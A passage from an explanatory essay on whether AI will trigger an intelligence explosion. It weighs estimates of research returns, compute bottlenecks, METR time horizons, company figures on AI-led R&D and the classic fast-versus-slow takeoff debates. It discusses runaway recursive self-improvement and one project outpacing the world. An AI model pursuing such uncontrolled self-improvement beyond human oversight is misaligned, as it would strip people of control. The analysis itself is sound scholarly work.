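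They propose a second method that uses figures from OpenAI. If software has been improving at a steady rate, *r* is simply the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Since late 2022, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, which are continuous growth rates of 0.85 and 1.3. Ho and Whitfill give computing a weight of two-thirds, because that is roughly its share of research spending. Software efficiency has grown about threefold a year, a rate of 1.1. So

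*r* ≈ 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

which is just below the threshold.

In a software-driven explosion, however, only the labour grows. If computing has a weight of two-thirds, doubling the researchers without adding chips multiplies total research by 2^⅓, an increase of about 26%. Allowing for this divides every estimate of *r* by three, so even the 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6. Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold acceleration in 17 months leaves out this penalty.

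The estimates may also be too high because they come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on the extra computing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They estimated that efficiency rose about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes that help more as models get bigger, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That leaves a factor of only about 2.6 that doesn't depend on size. A company that stopped adding chips would keep its existing gains, but it could no longer count on growth in computing to make its next ideas more valuable.

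Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates ignore improvements that come after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and they may undervalue an AI that has ideas no existing researcher would have. Ho and Whitfill think new experiments would settle more than further analysis of the old data. They suggest, for example, giving research teams different computing budgets at random and seeing how much each team discovers.

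### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If a company's workforce grew from a few thousand people to 20 million automated researchers while its chips stayed the same, each researcher could run only a tiny fraction of the experiments a human researcher runs now. How much that would matter depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

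Economists measure how easily computing and researchers can replace each other with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company will use σ% more computing per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of chips limits what any number of researchers can achieve. If σ is zero, the company needs researchers and computing in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road.

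The limit can be low or high. If *K* is the computing available for research and *L* the number of researchers, with equal weights, the usual formula for total research is

(½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows from 1 without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and total research approaches (½)^(1/ρ). When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the limit is 2, so infinitely many researchers would only double the research. When σ is 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the limit is 32. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses this second case, in which even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AIs would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

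Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and the companies increased their computing per employee by a larger factor than the relative price fell. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that computing and researchers are easy substitutes.

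Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing itself got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

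The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing each company used to train its models, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is doubtful for a different reason. If it were right, allowing for the size of the leading models shouldn't have changed the answer.

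If σ is below 1, a software-driven explosion could happen only if new ideas got so much easier to find as software improved that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

But better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs. A company that halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This doesn't help if a useful experiment must use a fixed share of the computing that went into the company's largest model, say a hundredth, because its data centres can still run only so many experiments of that size. Researchers would then have to learn more from smaller experiments. They already use small training runs to predict how large models will perform, and if AI could get the same information from runs a thousandth of the size,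 the company could do a thousand times as many. A single improvement like this would raise the limit on research, but the loop would keep accelerating only if the predictions kept getting better.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the rest. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the remaining tenth would take as long as before, so the whole could become at most ten times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*) times as fast.

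| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow an intelligence explosion, using the example in which a tenth of the work can't be sped up, so the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The arithmetic is right, but even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous. The calculation also assumes that the human share of the work stays at a tenth. In practice, AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do before, and each time the human share halves, the maximum speed-up doubles.

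The speed of automation matters. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) treats AI as one part of an economy where progress in each field helps others. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even with some tasks slowing progress. Nobody has good data on which tasks will hold progress back or how much they will matter.

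### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli applies the same idea to software alone, using a model that separates capability from efficiency, and then tries to estimate its parameters. As the level of AI technology *A* rises, the share of research tasks that only people can do, 1 − α, shrinks as *A*^(−μ), while the work AI does per chip grows as *A*^η. The human share never reaches zero, so there is always a bottleneck.

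The bottleneck is looser than the simple arithmetic suggests, because people move to the tasks that still need them and extra output on one task can partly make up for a shortage on another. With *L* human researchers, the most research the company could produce with unlimited automated labour is

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ measures how easily *tasks* can replace one another. If they can't at all, σ is zero, and a human share of 10% limits the speed-up to ten times, as in the table. With the same human share and Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is more than 350 times.

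The two returns that have to be above 1 are then:

- efficiency returns, λη/β, which count how many times the supply of automated labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles;
- capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), which count how many times the limit set by human tasks doubles.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86. He has no list of research tasks for measuring capability, so he uses METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer, and estimates how much working time goes into tasks of each length. On his figures, every time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Because companies also kept adding computing power, he credits only 46% of the horizon's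 growth to software.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. The opposite happens in 7%, and neither improves fast enough in the remaining 7%. The 49% figure reflects the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

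The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI is getting more efficient. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Even this may understate the uncertainty. The 0.92 for efficiency returns is a weighted average of four estimates. Three are 0.92, 0.99 and 1.17, but the fourth, based on the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of model size, is only 0.09. Tadepalli's simulations almost never draw a value that low, since 95% of draws fall between 0.42 and 2.02. If the lowest estimate is the right one for a company with a fixed stock of chips, the probability of an explosion is much lower than 49%.

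The capability estimate rests on little data about long tasks. METR has measured human completion times for only 15 of the tasks longer than four hours, and for none longer than 18.5 hours, while a research project can take months. Tadepalli gets a lower estimate of how much work AI takes over with each doubling by including tasks as short as an hour, but this would still leave capability returns at about 1.4.

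The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, and that need could make an explosion harder. On the other hand, it doesn't include full automation, and it counts AI that is better than any person at choosing what to work on only as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli presents the model as a theory of what AI labour could contribute and leaves the other uses of computing for later work.

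### Data, training time and limits on parallel work

Language models have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of this text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts. AI research shares some of the advantages of these fields, because an agent can change a training program, run it, and see whether the result is better.

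Skeptics doubt that this will work well enough. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, says that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI first needs data to master researching new models. Davidson expects money to solve the problem. The article mentions guesses that companies already use about 20% of their computing to generate data, which would mean that each spends billions on it. Spending that much would show how much companies want the data, but not that they can buy what AI needs to learn good research judgement.

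The time needed to train models is a harder limit to overcome. If training each generation still took three months and progress were ten times as fast as today, each new model would have to improve on the last by as much as models now improve in two and a half years. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, or by finding ways to train to the same standard with less computing. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how much these methods can shorten the wait.

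Some work also has to happen in sequence. If researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next, adding more researchers doesn't let them skip the wait. The growth equation doesn't include this limit, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Economists have mostly tested such equations on economies that grow by a few percent a year, far from the conditions of an intelligence explosion.

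Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative model proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, who has since written *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). In it, the amount of research a company can usefully do at once depends on how good its software already is. Adding researchers beyond that point achieves very little until the software improves. If the limit on yearly progress rises only in proportion to the quality of the software, growth can be exponential but no faster. Exponential growth could still be very fast. Ho and Whitfill note that this model is harder to estimate from data than the original.

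### Physical limits

Most of Thorstad's examples of the physical limits that must eventually push *r* below 1 involve hardware. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits make it harder to keep adding computing power, but they do less to slow a software-driven loop, which uses the chips a company already has.

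Estimates of how much more efficient AI software can become vary enormously. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assume that once AI has automated AI research, efficiency can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches effective limits. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, since the effective computing behind AI training has been growing about tenfold a year. Even the low end is a millionfold improvement, far more than the 360-fold that the tenfold acceleration requires. But no measurement could currently confirm the assumed range.

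### Later or never?

Most of these frictions would delay superintelligence without preventing it. A shortage of chips for experiments eases whenever a company adds more, and people can keep doing any research tasks that still need them. A three-month training run also doesn't limit how good the finished model can be. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and his objections concern how fast it would grow afterwards.

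Diminishing returns could cause a very long delay, though, if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. If β is 1, a team of fixed size improves its software by the same amount every year. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a thousandfold improvement would then take about 375 years. Steady growth in resources would shorten the delay, but with *r* at 1, software improves only as fast as the research effort grows. At 5% a year, a thousandfold improvement would still take about 140 years. Nobody knows whether superintelligence needs a thousandfold improvement. But without a strong feedback loop, its arrival within this century could depend on large investments continuing for decades.

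Physical limits could prevent superintelligence if they lay just above the human level, but this is unlikely because computers already have advantages over brains in speed, memory and ease of copying. A shortage of real-world feedback seems a more realistic obstacle. An AI might become far better than people at mathematics and programming within months but still have to wait years for medical trial results before it met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

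## Is there a threshold, and has it been reached?

A tripwire suggests a line with little happening before it and a great deal after it. Urban put the line at the ability to build a superintelligence. That doesn't help anyone who wants to know how close we are, because nobody can be sure that a species has this ability until it has used it. Researchers therefore look for lines that come earlier, and three get most of the attention:

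- **Human-level generality.** An AI system matches people across most cognitive tasks, which is the usual meaning of AGI.
- **Full automation of AI research and development (R&D).** AI can do all the work of building better AI. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the ability to make improvements without human help that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** AI is enough to make AI progress speed up, with no growth in human labour or computing power.

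A system could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. One that matched the average person at everything would count as AGI on many definitions, but it couldn't do AI research, because the average person can't. A system could also match the best researchers but cost far more to run than they earn. Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate AI research before most other work, because the research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. A company could then develop new models without human researchers while those models still failed at legal work.

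Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for acceleration. If the returns to research effort, *r*, are below 1, progress slows down even when machines do all the work. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if better AI raises research output enough, progress accelerates while people still do part of the work.

The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Progress then slows once the other process uses almost all the computing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt" and think uneven progress is likely to cause some.

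Money complicates the last candidate because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop is slower than the software one, but with it included, progress could accelerate even if software alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

Even specialists disagree about the terms. In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recounts that the group soon had to clarify what the phrase meant. He writes that if it includes a process that AI greatly speeds up but in which people still do some steps, recursive self-improvement already seems to be happening.

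### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson used the blog Overcoming Bias to debate how sudden the change would be. Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would become far more capable than anything else, in weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction grows by itself if *k* is above 1 and dies out if *k* is below 1, unless neutrons keep arriving from outside. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006. At that value the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double, but a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so the pile's output doubled roughly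 every two minutes.

The last layer of the pile was much like the ones before it, but adding it made the nuclear chain reaction self-sustaining. Yudkowsky thought that AI would have a similar critical point. Before that point, an AI would improve mainly because people worked on it. After it, each improvement the AI made to itself would lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of the same size.

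His other main evidence was human evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, and the difference arose in a few million years of ordinary natural selection. Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence had steeply diminishing returns, each further gain should have taken evolution longer than the last, but the fossil record doesn't show that slowdown. The practical results were also much larger than the change in the brain, since only humans build nuclear reactors. Evolution achieved this without any feedback loop, because early humans couldn't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself.

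If Yudkowsky is right, the last years before superintelligence could look fairly ordinary. AI would be a useful technology, perhaps without much effect on the economy, until one project suddenly left the rest of the world behind.

### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson doubted that a single project could do this. He argued that most innovations are small and come from all over the economy, and that firms copy, buy and trade them. In his view, a mind's power comes mostly from its huge stock of knowledge and skills, which one team can't produce by itself, and much less from a few clever ideas about its design.

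He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help his team make still better tools. The tools did help, but the laboratory never pulled far ahead of everyone else, and most of the products based on its ideas came from other companies.

Hanson still expected fast change. By his estimates, human output doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But Hanson expected much of the economy to speed up together, so the first superintelligence would have many rivals almost as capable.

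So far, the history of language models supports Hanson on two points. The models became general by absorbing an enormous amount of human knowledge, and no company has kept a long lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Yudkowsky was closer on another point, since a handful of companies produce most of the advances, using fairly similar methods. A four-month lead could also matter much more if progress sped up. If progress became ten times as fast, that lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

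### Christiano's doublings

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the dispute measurable in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its current growth rate of about 3% a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. The earlier system will already be very valuable and widely used. Companies also invest heavily in anything that almost works, which makes it less likely that one project will find a huge gain that everyone else has missed.

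Christiano answers the argument from evolution by pointing out that natural selection wasn't favouring skill at science or technology in chimpanzees. These abilities may have appeared suddenly because selection began to favour them, or something close to them, only late. AI developers aim for useful abilities all the time, so he expects AI's abilities to rise more smoothly.

Despite its name, a slow takeoff would have dramatic effects on the world *before* superintelligence arrived. No large economy is growing at anything like 19% a year, so these effects have not appeared yet. If superintelligence arrived next year and world output soon began to double every year, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's definition.

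### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as *optimization power*, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by *recalcitrance*, how hard the system is to improve. The *crossover* is the point after which most of the optimization power comes from the system itself. Until then, the pace depends mainly on people and could be slow. Once the system passes the crossover, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance also rises quickly. The crossover could come before or after AI reaches the human level, and Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

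A simple calculation shows how these positions fit together. Let *x* be the amount of further progress that each unit of progress causes by making AI more useful in research. One unit of progress from human effort then leads to

1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *x*)

units in total. If *x* is 0.5, the total is 2, and AI is responsible for half of it, which roughly corresponds to Bostrom's crossover. If *x* is 0.9, the total is 10. At 1 the sum becomes infinite, and the process no longer needs human effort to keep it going, as in Fermi's pile when *k* reached 1.

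If *x* rises gradually, progress becomes several times as fast before the loop can sustain itself, which gives people plenty of warning. If a single new model raises *x* from 0.3 to 1.5, they get almost none. Yudkowsky's comparison allows for a warning, because Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile grew and could predict roughly when it would go critical.

### Has AI reached human-level generality?

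Some people think the threshold has been reached. In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AGI, or even superintelligence, "is certainly here", but that people still lived basically the same lives. He quoted Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental".

Gary Marcus wrote *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both said that the singularity had begun. He argued that no definition of the word fitted the facts. For example, people can still switch the systems off, and the future hasn't become impossible to foresee.

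Sosin's test is to talk to the model Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and ask which is smarter. This tests conversational ability better than the ability to do work. The best systems still fail at most long professional tasks, so on stricter definitions they haven't reached the human level. But if Smith and Sosin are right that AI has already reached it, no intelligence explosion followed, so human-level generality isn't the tripwire.

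### Time horizons

To measure time horizons, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, one of about three and a half hours. The horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

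To find a system's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. When a system can do nearly all of them, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR now considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Even below that, a correction to its statistical model in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because timing a month-long task requires paying a skilled person for a month.

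This makes extrapolation risky. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. If it doubles every three months, it will reach about 8,200 hours by mid-2028, or four years of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 230 hours, or six weeks. Chan and colleagues say some tentative extrapolations have AI doing months-long research projects by then. The time horizon also has no clear threshold, because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to do before it can take over AI research.

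### What the companies report

The companies' own figures are more direct evidence of automation. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its own software) in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Its engineers also merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

But research didn't necessarily become eight times as fast, because people still have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that the company has shown only that it can write code faster, entirely under human control, and that AGI will require new ideas.

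Users' estimates of their own productivity aren't very reliable either. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while staff at Anthropic estimated a gain of about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

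In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

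By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

To make the index, Anthropic had its own models rate its internal records, such as Slack messages. There is no standard method for this, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. The share could also rise without AI replacing researchers. If agents run thousands of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, they lead a larger share of the work even though people do as much as before.

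OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But Help Net Security, citing OpenAI's data in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene, so the agents can save researchers a lot of time but can't replace them.

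### Research questions without an answer key

Many demonstrations of automated research give the AI a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the parts of research that have no such score. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

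Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering went well. Apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix, the agents needed no human help to review the literature, repair faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Before the test, eleven collaborators had answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine expected that they would.

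The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. Their initial ideas were sensible and similar to those of the original authors, but they dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but chose a method after five. The agents received automated reviews that identified many of the flaws the human experts later found, but they added caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. Each spent less than half its budget, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

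Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's authors, had also argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. To check whether the result was specific to one system, the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and found nearly all the same failures. They haven't yet published tests of newer models.

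It is also unclear how much the missing skill matters. If progress at AI companies comes mostly from improving things they can measure, agents could speed it up greatly without writing a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the companies' work is like this. Their results do count against the claim that AI can already replace AI researchers altogether.

### Is progress already accelerating?

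In one of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. A smaller speed-up is still possible. In May 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview looked like a jump, but it was a single model, and Anthropic might have achieved it with an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat.

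In a more recent report, METR analyzed Anthropic's private data and found an acceleration that began in late 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, published in November 2026, quotes the report's main conclusions. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps about 80%. Outsiders can't check these conclusions because the report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own index of model ability.

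The 80% refers only to the *extra* speed. If progress became 1.5 times as fast, for example, AI would account for 80% of the additional 0.5, which is 0.4 out of 1.5, or about 27% of all progress. That would be well short of Bostrom's crossover.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimated that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion lists his main reasons: OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability should speed up research less than the last, further progress needs far more money and computing, and there was no sign yet of an acceleration. METR's later report casts doubt on the last reason, at least for Anthropic. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he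 could be doing the same.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. In about three years, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to what he describes as solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because a persistent system can find many easy gains that nobody has had time to look for. If he is right, AI's weak results in research today could be a poor guide to next year's.

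### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop's strength by multiplying three numbers. If the product is above 1, the loop can sustain itself.

The returns to research effort come to about 1 on their figures, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Next comes the gain in ability from better software. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and estimate that multiplying software efficiency by ten adds about 15 points. (In the continuous units that the equation uses, this is 6.5.) The last number is how much more productive research becomes with each additional point, and it would have to be at least

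1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

So each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this estimate, the loop would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI had no clear effect on productivity at first and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. Over 16 points, productivity therefore rose about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

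The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues mention. A result above 1 would be self-sustaining.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Software improves 3-fold a year | Software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Naam's estimate that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, near the top left of the table. The bottom-right value is already above 1, but it combines the highest estimate of software progress with a productivity gain that is probably too large. It also assumes that research effort grew only threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.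 Research effort may therefore be growing faster now, which would lower all the numbers in the table.

Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration, which suggests that the lower values are more likely. By the formula 1 / (1 − *x*), a loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without it. Either the loop is weaker than that, or its effects haven't had time to build up.

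Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added more than the earlier ones. For example, if the last four of the 16 points had doubled productivity, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues also think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. A better estimate would require the companies to reveal how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, but they have published very little about this.

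## Could people decide not to build superintelligence?

The loop in which AI improves AI still depends on people, who pay for the chips and decide what to train. As long as it does, they could decide to stop. Urban's "when, not whether" claim assumes that they won't, or that a decision to stop won't last.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls a general version of this assumption the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless efforts to develop science and technology "effectively cease". He argues that neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, so a project that would take a huge effort today may one day take so little that somebody does it anyway. On this view, funding decisions can change the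 order in which capabilities arrive but not, in the long run, which ones arrive.

Bostrom sees two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, while continuing the rest of science. A permanent refusal to build superintelligence would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture doesn't show that such a refusal would fail. The argument that it would fail rests on Bostrom's reason for believing the conjecture, which is that the effort required keeps falling.

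The conjecture also sets no deadline. If people held off for 300 years and then built a superintelligence, it would still be true.

### Disasters, reluctance and prevention

Chalmers allows for refusal by making his argument conditional on the absence of defeaters. Some defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. A nuclear war could destroy the chip factories and halt AI research for decades, but it would only delay superintelligence unless it killed everyone or left the survivors unable to rebuild an industrial economy. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of machines more intelligent than people.

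He thinks the most likely obstacles are a lack of desire to build such machines and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. He doubts whether prevention could work "indefinitely". When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent the machines from being built, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build them first.

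Keeping a ban in place indefinitely is demanding because even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year has about an even chance of lasting 34 years, but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.7%. The risk might also change over time, falling as people got used to living without superintelligence or rising as building it got cheaper.

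Chalmers suggests that systems more intelligent than people might also decline to build successors, either because they were designed that way or because they saw that it wasn't in their interests. The first such system could probably build a successor if it were strongly motivated to, but other systems might stop a later one from doing so.

### Why each side might build anyway

The West Point argument describes a race. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, analyses races like this with a simple game in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a powerful weapon. A country that builds loses one unit, and a country that builds alone also takes everything the other has, which is worth ten units. In each cell below, the first number is A's result and the second is B's.

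| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
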